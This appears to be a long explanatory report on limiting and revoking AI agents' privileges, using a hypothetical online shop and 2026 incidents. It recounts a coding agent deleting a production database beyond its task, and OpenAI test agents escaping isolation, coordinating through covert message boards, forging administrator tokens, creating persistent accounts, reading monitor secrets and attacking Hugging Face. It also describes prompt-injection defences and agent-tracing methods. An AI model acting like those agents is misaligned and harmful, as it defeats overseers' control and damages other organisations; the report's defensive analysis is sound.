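The policy rules remove one of two permissions that are dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read an uploaded file may not also send web requests, since it could leak the file. When applied after the trained model, the rules had nothing to remove, because the model never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested the rules without the model, as a fallback in case an attacker bypassed it. Alone, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk points in three departments' roles, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the pair, and lost it because the department's role also contained the other. Noyan suggests blocking an agent only when it has used one permission and tries to use the other, but has not tested this.

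All 600 requests were legitimate, so the experiment measured how much unnecessary access the system removes, not how well it withstands an attack. An attacker who can alter a task's description can make the model grant too much access. The training and test requests also came from the same six departments, so the model may have learned patterns specific to those departments and might do worse in a new one.

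The shop has a more basic difficulty, because it can't tell from the initial request all the privileges the agent will need. An office request such as "email this report to the auditor" names most of what it requires, but "checkout is failing" doesn't mention the database, and the agent finds out about the connection limit only after reading the logs. The shop could use a model like Noyan's to set the starting privileges, but it would still need a way to change them during the run.

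### Showing the agent what its access costs

The usual way to change an agent's privileges during a run is to ask a person, and people rarely refuse. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Agents don't reliably limit themselves either. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time.

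Parkinson and colleagues argue that the planner, the part of an agent that chooses its actions, usually has no way to compare how much access each option requires. Their October 2026 proposal, elastic least privilege, would put a price on it. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can acquire more, within limits set by its owner, by spending from a budget that slowly refills. The planner sees what each option would add to its costs and what its unused access is costing, and it can give access back early. The cost per minute is

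*s* × Σ (*h* × *w*),

summed over everything the agent holds above its baseline. The weight *w* reflects how much power the access gives, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a combination that the organisation has forbidden.

The paper's example forbids an agent from combining three things: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send information out. With one of these, *s* is 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the system always refuses the third. The agent can't reset this by giving up access, because it may still have the sensitive data in its working memory.

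In the example, a coding agent has to repair a public project. It already reads comments from strangers, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then adds write access for six more and gives both back, uses 93 units, including a small addition for the repeated request. If it had asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

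Nobody has tested whether agents respond to such prices. The figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea, and they warn against treating the figures as results. A language model has no natural reason to save its budget, and one that tried to might leave the job unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues propose an experiment comparing agents given no cost information, agents told to prefer low privileges, agents shown the costs, and agents shown the costs and given an enforced budget.

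The enforced parts are more convincing than the prices, because they work whatever the planner does. A separate service issues the credentials, keeps the budget and refuses the forbidden combination. Helpers draw on their parent's budget, so an agent can't get more access by starting helpers. A budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but a hijacked agent can leak a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore either forbid access whose misuse nobody can undo or require approval for each use.

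The shop's remediation agent reads logs containing text from strangers and can change things by restarting checkout, so it already has two of the three parts of the forbidden combination. It could therefore make repairs only if it never saw sensitive data. But the logs also record what customers type into forms. If that includes names and addresses, the shop would have to remove personal details from the logs before the agent read them.

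### When every call is allowed and the result is still wrong

Suppose an office agent can read the staff calendar and post on the staff noticeboard. Maria's colleagues have put her surprise party in the calendar and hidden the entry from her. Somebody asks the agent to post a summary of the week's events, and it includes the party. Both calls, reading the calendar and posting the summary, were within the agent's privileges. A guard that checked only the second call would find an authorized agent using the noticeboard as intended. If the agent had posted before reading the calendar, the same two calls would have done no harm.

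*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) identifies harm from a combination of authorized actions as one of the features that distinguish agents from models that only answer questions. Microsoft makes a similar point about an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent do things that nobody approved as a whole.

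The guard has to track where information came from to catch the party announcement. Ji and colleagues built a framework called SEAgent that does this by drawing a graph of each round of work, with arrows showing how information moves between users, agents, tools and document stores. People label these beforehand, with an AI model's help, according to how trustworthy, private or sensitive they are. The rules describe forbidden paths through the graph. A rule against passing private calendar entries to a public noticeboard would have blocked the announcement. Security engineers call this mandatory access control, because the programs it controls can't change the rules.

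Ji and colleagues wrote four rules for SEAgent and tested them on two standard collections of attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads. In AgentDojo, one of the collections, the attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Fewer than 1% succeeded against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from each other. In the other collection, when the instructions came from a document store, up to 55% of attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT, depending on the category, and none succeeded against SEAgent.

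SEAgent's rules rarely interfered with ordinary work. They wrongly blocked no benign tasks that used one or two tools, and 5% (two tasks) of those that used more. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors. It would also remove the protection against text on a site that almost anyone can edit.

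The effect on the quality of the work is less clear. In one version of the test, SEAgent did about as well as the unprotected agent. In another, which used the framework's own memory system, its accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50%, against 74% for the unprotected agent, but it did slightly better on one-tool tasks and clearly better on longer ones. The evidence on several agents working together is more limited. Ji and colleagues used a worked example to show that a rule would stop the smart-lock attack, but they switched the rules off for their larger multi-agent test because its tools were simulated.

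SEAgent's perfect score against attacks depends on correct labels and on rules written for the kinds of attack in the test. If no rule matches a call, SEAgent allows it, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default. SEAgent also relies on the assumption that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile text prompts it to.

The rule against acting on outside text is too broad for the remediation agent. If applied to the shop's logs, it would block any repair the agent attempted after reading them. SEAgent can ask a person instead of refusing, but that would mean waking the engineer. The shop would do better with a narrow exception that lets the agent restart checkout after reading the logs but do nothing more serious, since an unnecessary restart does little harm.

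### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In spring 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane. He said the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

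Crane's account relies partly on an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* recommends treating such details with skepticism, because a chatbot's report on itself can be unreliable. A model can produce a plausible confession even if it does not describe what led to the action. Railway confirms the main events, though.

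The token made the deletion possible. Railway says in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the agent found a long-lived token on a developer's machine, and that the token covered the whole account. The Verge reports that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed that kind of access. If the token had covered only the test environment, Railway would have refused to delete the live data even if the agent had made the same bad guess.

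The agent also made a choice nobody had asked for. By Crane's account there was no attacker or planted instruction, so a filter for hostile text would have found nothing. ITPro quotes the agent admitting it broke every principle it had been given. PocketOS had apparently told the agent how to behave, but the instructions didn't prevent the deletion.

The damage was so bad because the deletion could not be undone. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the API had always authenticated the caller and carried out the request, because automated deployment scripts relied on that. It handled the agent's request in the same way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer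 other than PocketOS asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent.

Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data. It now keeps volumes deleted through the API for 48 hours as well, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway is also reassessing how finely its tokens divide permissions. A narrower token would have prevented this deletion, while the 48-hour delay helps with any mistaken deletion, including one by an agent authorized to delete data. But the delay wouldn't have kept PocketOS's service running until the data was recovered, and no delay helps once an agent has sent private data to a stranger.

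### Credentials the agent finds or makes

Noyan argues that a credential missing from an agent's context "cannot be misused", however capable or evasive the agent is. Narrow privileges are attractive mainly because they don't require anyone to predict what the agent will try. The argument is correct for a single secret that the agent truly cannot reach.

Withholding a credential from an agent helps only if the agent can't reach another copy or an equivalent credential. In the PocketOS incident, the agent used a token it had found on the machine, so carefully choosing which credentials to issue to it would not have prevented the deletion.

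An agent may also be able to create a credential. If its privileges include making accounts, issuing tokens or changing roles, it can give itself whatever the shop withheld, as agents did when they created administrator credentials in the Hugging Face incident described later. Or it may not need a credential, because another program will use its own on the agent's behalf, as the smart-lock agent did.

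Parkinson and colleagues' design has the same problem. Its guarantees hold only if the agent has no way to act except through the service that issues credentials, which they call their most demanding assumption. The service can count only the access it has issued, so its count leaves out a token that somebody left in a file or one that a tool has kept.

Isolation is therefore as important as the access list. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's argument that an agent needs limits on both the files and the network addresses it can reach, because a compromised agent can use unrestricted access to one to get around limits on the other. The remediation agent should run in a container that has no engineer's home directory and can connect only to the services the agent works with. The shop should also never give the agent's role the right to create accounts, tokens or roles, even if a task seems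 to call for it. Before the agent's first run, an engineer should log in to the container, search for anything that works as a credential, and try each one to see what it gives access to.

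## How does a distinct identity help people trace and stop an agent?

On the night the payments stopped, someone had set the connection limit on the shop's database far too low. The shop needs to find out who did it and prevent it from happening again. Suppose it was the shop's database agent, whose job includes adjusting that limit. How much the engineers can learn and how fast they can stop the agent depend on whether it acted under its own identity.

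### Two records of the same change

If the database agent shares a service account with other programs, the database's log entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T01:52:09Z",
  "service": "orders-db",
  "account": "svc-automation",
  "operation": "set connection limit",
  "old": 400,
  "new": 40,
  "outcome": "success"
}
```

If the agent has its own identity, and the token service puts the details of the task in its token, the entry for the same change could be:

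```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T01:52:09Z",
  "service": "orders-db",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/database",
  "version": "14",
  "run": "r-20261007-0150-03",
  "on_behalf_of": "lena",
  "grant": "g-8842",
  "workflow": "w-5c19",
  "operation": "set connection limit",
  "old": 400,
  "new": 40,
  "outcome": "success"
}
```

| Question | Shared account | Distinct identity |
|---|---|---|
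| What changed, and when? | The limit, at 01:52 | The limit, at 01:52 |
| Which agent? | Any program with the password | The database agent |
| Which run? | Unknown | The third of those that began at 01:50 |
| Which version? | Unknown | Version 14 |
| For whom? | Unknown | Lena, an engineer |
| Under which grant? | Whatever the account may do | g-8842, which the token service can look up |

The first entry would pass an ordinary audit. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AU-3 Content of Audit Events* (2025), its version of a standard NIST control, calls for most audit records to include the time, the component, the type of event, the identity of the user or subject, and the outcome. The entry has all of these, since "svc-automation" counts as an identity. But in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of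 security at the software company Immuta, points out that a log showing only a service account doesn't establish who authorized the access or why it was needed.

An engineer couldn't answer most of these questions from the agent's name alone, so the second entry also records the run, version, person and grant. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would have every entry record who requested the action, which agent planned it, and which agent carried it out, with which tool and under whose authority. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would also link the agent's lasting identifier to its model version and configuration. With the version in the log, the engineer can check whether the bad changes began with an update.

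### Which records to trust

The main reason to believe the second entry is that the database wrote it. The database received the request, made the change, and copied the run, person and grant from a token that the token service had signed. If the agent had supplied its own run number, it could have given the wrong one, by mistake or because planted text had misled it.

The agent also mustn't be able to alter the entry afterwards. NIST's control on this, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, covers the logging tools as well as the records, since an agent that can switch off logging doesn't need to delete anything. Open Security Architecture lists stricter options, including write-once storage and a physically separate system for the records. The shop's database should send each entry straight to a store where the agent has no privileges. An agent that gained administrator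 rights over the database could then stop new entries but couldn't remove old ones, and the sudden lack of entries would suggest that something was wrong.

Log entries from different services need a shared identifier so that investigators can connect them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but omits the agent that gave it the task, so an investigator can't tell where the task came from. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has one identifier for the whole workflow and another for the parent task. In the shop, the token service should create the workflow identifier when a task starts and copy it into every token for that task, including the helpers'. An engineer can then search for a workflow identifier such as w-5c19 and find every entry from checkout, the database and the token service. Without it,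 she would have to match the entries by time, which is hopeless when a hundred copies are running.

An agent's own transcript, the record of its prompts, reasoning and tool calls, doesn't meet these tests. The agent's software writes it, often on a machine where the agent can edit files, and it shows what the agent asked for, which may differ from what the database did. A copy is still worth keeping where the agent can't alter or delete it, because it may be the only record of the text the agent had read before making the change. Booth and colleagues asked in a concept paper how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof way. The shop can leave the logging of actions to the services, but there is no comparable solution for intent.

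Even a log that the agent can't alter may not convince an outsider. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) observes that with an ordinary log, a company writes, stores and displays the record of its own behaviour. If the shop and its payment provider dispute what the agent did, each will want its own record.

### Stopping the agent, in order

If the database agent is still making bad changes, the shop should disable its identity, end its runs, revoke the credentials it holds, stop its sub-agents, and then look for anything it left behind.

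The engineers should disable the identity first so that the agent can't get new credentials. If they began by revoking its token, the agent would request and receive another. They should suspend the agent at both the token service and the SPIRE server. Suspension preserves its name and history, so they can restore the agent quickly if the alarm was false.

An agent's actions can still take effect after its run is cancelled. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used small fixed programs without a language model and recorded exactly when each action took effect. In all six, at least one way of cancelling a run let an action take effect after the caller had learned that the run was cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool was running on a separate thread that the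 framework could not interrupt. Three of those five stopped cleanly when the tool ran in the framework's own event loop, but the sixth framework, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, did not.

Khan considers this less serious than a failure of an approval gate, because only the action in progress gets through. The tests don't measure how often it happens in practice, though Khan found public incident reports of the same kind of failure. Even one more change to the shop's database could do harm, so its engineers should cancel the run and shut down the agent's container, then check the database's log for anything that arrived later. They should also be careful about resuming a stopped run, because in both versions of LangGraph, a run that resumed after a pause for approval repeated the step from its start, including an action it had already taken.

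The next step is to cancel the agent's credentials. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program tells an issuer to cancel a token. Issuers must support this for refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens, but the standard only recommends it for the access tokens that services accept. Cancelling a refresh token may therefore leave an access token working until it expires. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that an incident tool could send to have an issuer revoke all of a user's tokens. The proposal is still a draft, and an issuer would have to extend it from users to agents.

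Sub-agents may hold their own tokens. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation "largely unsolved" where an agent can narrow a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer, because the issuer has no clear way to reach the tokens further down the chain. The shop largely avoids this problem by making every helper get its token from the token service, which can look up all the tokens issued for a workflow. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes another method, in which each token refers to its parent and a service checks the whole chain before accepting a token. Revoking one token then disables every token below it, but each level of delegation makes every request slower.

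Work that an agent has started can continue after its process stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations at other companies, and webhooks, which are standing instructions to call a program when something happens. A service may check the agent's token when it accepts a job but not again before running it. In the paper's scripted tests, which involved no real cloud provider, a scheduled action still took effect when the controller only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source. The action failed when the receiving service also refused everything that depended on the withdrawn authority.

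To find such leftovers, the engineers should search the audit trail for every account, key, role and scheduled job that the agent created, and then for whatever each new account created. The search should cover the minutes after the revocation, when some services had not yet applied it. Joe Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* cites a case at Amazon's cloud service in which a four-second delay was enough for someone to create new credentials with a deleted key.

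Some services don't confirm that they have stopped. Zhu and Wang's design reports such cases as "indeterminate" and never counts a timeout as success. Engineers should do the same when they close an incident.

### Why a shared credential makes people hesitate

Now suppose the database agent shares the account svc-automation with the nightly backup, the invoicing program and three other agents. Disabling the account would stop all six, and the engineers may not know what the other five are, because they all appear in the log under the same name.

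They could create new credentials for the five innocent programs before cancelling the old one, but the database agent would keep running while they did so. Or they could cancel it at once and accept that invoices and backups will fail. When they only suspect misuse, waiting is reasonable, because cancelling will certainly cause an outage and the agent may be doing no harm. With a distinct identity, a false alarm stops only one agent for a few minutes, so the engineers can act on weaker evidence.

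Separate identities don't completely solve the problem. Zhu and Wang describe one worker program that serves two tasks, each with its own authority. Shutting down the worker when one authority ends would interrupt valid work, while leaving it running might let it keep using the authority that has ended. They propose explicitly switching the worker to the remaining authority before it continues. The shop can't do this with a shared password, because there is nothing else to switch to.

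### How long misuse lasts

Suppose a thief copies one of the agent's tokens and can't renew it. Let *R* be the time left on the token, and let *D*, *C* and *P* be the times needed to detect the misuse, decide to act, and get the revocation to the services. If the services check for revocation, the misuse lasts

min(*R*, *D* + *C* + *P*).

If they check only the token's signature and expiry time, it lasts *R*, however quickly the engineers react.

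Some services check only a token's signature and never contact the issuer, while others ask the issuer whether the token is active. Both kinds are common. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes the first kind. The second kind can use the method defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), in which the service sends the token to the issuer and the issuer replies whether it is active. A service may store the reply to save time, but if it keeps replies for five minutes, it can go on accepting a revoked token for up to five minutes.

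Suppose a token that lasts 15 minutes is issued at 02:00 and misused from the start. After the alarm, the engineers need three minutes to decide whether to revoke it, and the revocation takes another minute to reach the services.

| Who is misusing it | Alarm | Ends if the service checks revocation | Ends if it checks only the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with one copied token | 02:06 | 02:10 | 02:15 |
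| A thief with one copied token | 02:20 | 02:15 | 02:15 |
| The agent, which can renew | 02:20 | 02:24 | 02:30 |

Checking for revocation shortens the thief's access by five minutes with the early alarm, but doesn't shorten it with the late alarm, because the token has expired before anyone notices the theft.

Short token lifetimes alone would never stop the agent itself, because it gets a new token whenever the old one expires. When the engineers disable its identity at 02:23, it still holds a token issued at 02:15, which a signature-only service accepts until 02:30. In the worst case, the agent renews its token just before they disable its identity, and the misuse lasts *D* + *C* + 15 minutes.

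Measuring revocation delay in minutes can be misleading for software. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) instead counts the unauthorised operations that the delay allows. At one request a second, which the paper treats as a human pace, a minute's delay allows 60. At that rate, the thief in the first row makes 600 requests before the revocation takes effect, or 900 if the service checks only the signature. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests limiting how many times a credential works. A token valid for three restarts allows no more than three, even if nobody notices the theft. Such a limit wouldn't have prevented the damage at PocketOS, which took only one deletion.

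The one minute allowed here for propagation may be too short. Leon, of the security company Aikido, deleted ten Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. The keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, even though Google's console stated that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Google's service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, so the delay depends heavily on the type of credential.

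Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a different balance. Microsoft's access tokens normally last an hour. They can last up to 28 hours where both the service and the user's software support immediate revocation, because Microsoft relies on a message to the service to end access early. That message can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. This arrangement stops misuse sooner if somebody detects it promptly, but otherwise lets it continue much longer. Changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect, so an account may keep its access for hours after an administrator removes it from a group.

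Microsoft also found that shorter token lifetimes made its products less reliable without eliminating the risk. The shop's database could check every change with the token service but accept a valid signature for reads. The shop would then have to decide what happens when the token service is down, since refusing every change could block the repair it needs.

All these delays come from systems for people and ordinary programs. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* compares revocation strategies for agents only in simulation, and no published study seems to measure how much sooner responders stop a real agent when it has its own identity. The case for a distinct identity is that it removes steps, such as working out what else uses the password.

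### What the name in the log leaves out

The second log entry shows that the database agent lowered the limit during a task for Lena, but not why. The entry would be the same whether Lena typed 40 when she meant 400, the agent misread her, or a line planted in a support ticket led it to make the change. The transcript can help narrow this down, though the agent's own explanation deserves the same caution as the PocketOS confession.

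If someone has stolen the agent's credential, the thief's requests appear in the log under the agent's name. Disabling the agent's identity still helps, because services that apply the change will refuse the credential no matter who presents it. But the engineers may then spend hours on the transcript of an agent that did nothing, while the thief keeps the access that made the theft possible. They can check for this by comparing the records of different services. If the platform recorded that run 03 ended at 01:51, a request under its name at 01:52 came from somewhere else. This is harder once a key has been deleted. Leon found that Google's console groups requests made with any deleted key under the label "UNKNOWN", so a thief still trying the key looks the same as a forgotten program using an old one.

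Long chains of delegation make attribution even harder. *Auditable Agents* says that tracing who caused an outcome across several agents "remains largely open", and proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain. The shop could easily measure this by picking fifty database changes from last month and trying to trace each one to a person or an alarm. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace every consequential action, confirm that it stayed within the delegated authority, and contest it afterwards.

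The shop's identifiers also mean little to anyone outside it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when somebody else's agent causes harm. The victim can see the agent's requests but not the account behind them. The company hosting the model has logs tied to that account, but no efficient way to find the right session.

One way to trace an agent is to plant something recognisable where it will read it, such as an invented reference code in a support message. An authorized body, such as a law-enforcement agency, then gives the code and a narrow time window to the model's host, which searches its logs for the code and finds the account. In tests on agents that handled messages, browsed the web or carried out cyber tasks, this worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. An operator who is hiding can rewrite incoming text to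 remove the code, so the marker can instead be a feature that the agent needs for its work, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. This reportedly held up against attempts to evade it.

The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on his own computers, and it requires the host's cooperation. It also works only while the agent is still reading what its victim sends. Chocron and colleagues recount that Hugging Face detected and contained the 2026 attack on it, but nothing in the traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

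## What did shared credentials change in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of OpenAI's agents had shared a single credential, and some had used it to gain administrator rights inside OpenAI. But OpenAI withdrew that credential before the attack on Hugging Face began, which weakens the incident as evidence for giving each agent its own identity.

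The two main accounts of the incident both came out in August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. For the other, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices, who published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Most of the agents in both accounts were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use a weakness in software. Each worked in its own container with no direct route to the internet. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure their full capabilities. Both accounts count each run as a separate agent, and about 95% of the agents in the attack were runs of one internal research model.

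### One credential for many runs

The agents needed software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. OpenAI didn't want them downloading packages from the public internet, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. By design, many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. OpenAI says they did so with the shared credential and without exploiting any flaw. The containers isolated the agents from each other, but every agent could write to the same store and read what the others had written.

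Separate credentials probably wouldn't have prevented the notes. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in July could post messages with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, because Artifactory isn't designed to hide its users' activity from one another. Agents with separate credentials would still have had those permissions. Separate credentials would have let an engineer see which run wrote a note, but OpenAI would have had to change the service to stop the notes, for example by giving each run its own package store.

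### From package user to administrator

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. The service renews tokens on request, and a flaw in an old part of the renewal process let a user with ordinary access obtain an administrator's token. Within 22 minutes of obtaining one, agents had created two administrator accounts of their own. They also installed add-on scripts that let them run commands on the Artifactory server.

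The new accounts had their own credentials, so they could outlast both the token and the run that created them. The agents got permission to create accounts through the flaw, not from OpenAI, so a careful choice of role would not have been enough to prevent this.

Separate credentials for each run would not have stopped a run from exploiting the flaw, since it worked for anyone with ordinary access. But afterwards, OpenAI might have been able to use Artifactory's log to identify the run that requested the administrator token, and could have cut off that run without disturbing the rest.

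### The first alert, and a run that continued

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was probing machines across the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that it was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons.

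The responders already knew which evaluation was responsible and could have stopped all of it, so reluctance to disable a shared account that many programs depend on does not explain why they let it continue. That decision was the serious mistake, and a more detailed log might not have changed it.

Agents kept using Artifactory heavily for another week, until the traffic overwhelmed it late on 4 July. The engineers who came to repair it on 5 July found an unauthorised administrator account, the scripts and changed settings. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a fresh copy of Artifactory running. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI had blocked the flawed renewal process and restricted the requests agents could make.

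According to OpenAI, responders identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still weren't aware of it or its importance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

### The attack began without the shared credential

Less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the public internet through Artifactory again, this time by exploiting a different flaw. They also started new message boards. On the main one, they used folder names as messages instead of writing notes in files, as the agents in May had done.

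On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents combined these credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own software. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of machines managed together). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face said the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets, which appeared related to ExploitGym or a similar test.

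Removing the shared credential therefore didn't prevent the attack, but OpenAI had not replaced it with separate ones. OpenAI's timeline shows agents using parts of the rebuilt Artifactory without logging in, and on 9 July the service issued them anonymous tokens valid for a year. (The agents failed to turn these into administrator rights.) Anonymous access is even harder to trace than use of a shared credential, so the weeks before and after the rebuild aren't a fair comparison of shared and separate credentials.

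How each step worked still gives a fair idea of what separate credentials inside OpenAI would have done. The last column below is an inference from this, and neither account includes it.

| Step | What the agents used | Probable effect of separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving notes, from May | The shared credential, as issued | Each note has a known author |
| Administrator rights, 26 June | The shared credential and a flaw in Artifactory | The flaw still works, but the log can name the run |
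| Reaching the internet, 8 July | A different flaw in Artifactory | The same |
| Entering Hugging Face, 10–13 July | Hugging Face users' exposed credentials and flaws in its software | None at Hugging Face |
| Administrator rights again, 13 July | A signing key stolen through another flaw | Very little once the agents have the key |
| Administrator rights again, 19 July | Leftover copies of signing material | Very little |

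The clearest case is Hugging Face, where the agents used tokens that belonged to its users. Any names OpenAI had given the agents would therefore not have appeared in Hugging Face's logs.

OpenAI's report establishes that runs shared a credential and that agents used it on their way to administrator rights. It doesn't establish that separate identities would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and anyone who sells them on that basis is claiming too much. A better argument is that separate identities might have helped OpenAI find the responsible runs sooner, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Companies that sell identity software recommend a distinct identity for every agent. SpruceID made that case to NIST before the incident, so its argument can't rest on it.

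### How leftover signing material restored administrator rights

Artifactory signs its tokens with a secret key. Anyone who gets that key can write a token that names any user and grants any privilege, and Artifactory will accept it.

On 13 July, agents exploited a flaw that let them run their own code inside Artifactory and stole the signing key. They used it to forge an administrator's token, then listed the service's users, groups and permissions. They left the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read without logging in.

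Agents in a separate evaluation found these leftovers on 19 July. They ran on a different internal model, in the same family as OpenAI's later Astra model. They decrypted the key, forged a new administrator token and had control of Artifactory again. OpenAI points out that agents that could create new administrator credentials didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the server.

Most of the usual clean-up doesn't remove this kind of access. Ending the first agents' runs, deleting their accounts or revoking all their tokens doesn't affect the key, so the next agent can sign another token. Even deleting the files from Artifactory would have been unreliable, because agents had also copied a signing key to an outside site. The dependable remedy is to replace the key and make the service reject everything signed with the old one. If the online shop suspects that someone has copied its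 token service's signing key, it should do this first, even though every agent will then need a new token.

### The alert of 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls by roles associated with Artifactory. Such calls might check an account's permissions or request new credentials. A program that installs packages rarely needs to make many of them, so they can be a good warning sign.

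Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores its credentials, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. They had also taken full control of the machine running Artifactory and created another administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning.

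In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, any one of which could have let an agent regain access. It also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that they had started. OpenAI doesn't say which runs created the administrator accounts or how long each had existed.

When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and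 the outside account that the agents had used for storage. Shared clues like these linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, as an agent identity recognised by both companies might have done.

### A narrow credential that held

One episode inside Hugging Face does support least privilege. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells to the public, ran code on a production server and obtained the temporary credentials of the machine it was on. With these it could read information about that machine and the workload it was running on. When it tried to list more of the cluster or read the secrets stored there, the system refused, because the credentials, though genuine, allowed little.

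Other agents found credentials that gave wider access. An agent running the research model used a server's service account to read a secret that belonged to Hugging Face's access-management tool. The secret let the agent see about 54 possible destinations and gave it a read-only administrator's view of a cluster. The narrow credential limited the agent that held it, but Hugging Face had left a more powerful one where the same kind of server could read it.

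Revoking credentials also worked, but late. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues quote several of them finding that their keys no longer worked, including one that posted on the message board that its token was now invalid. By then the attack had faded, because a large share of the agents had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended those runs, but they don't know what it was.

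### What METR and Redwood Research counted

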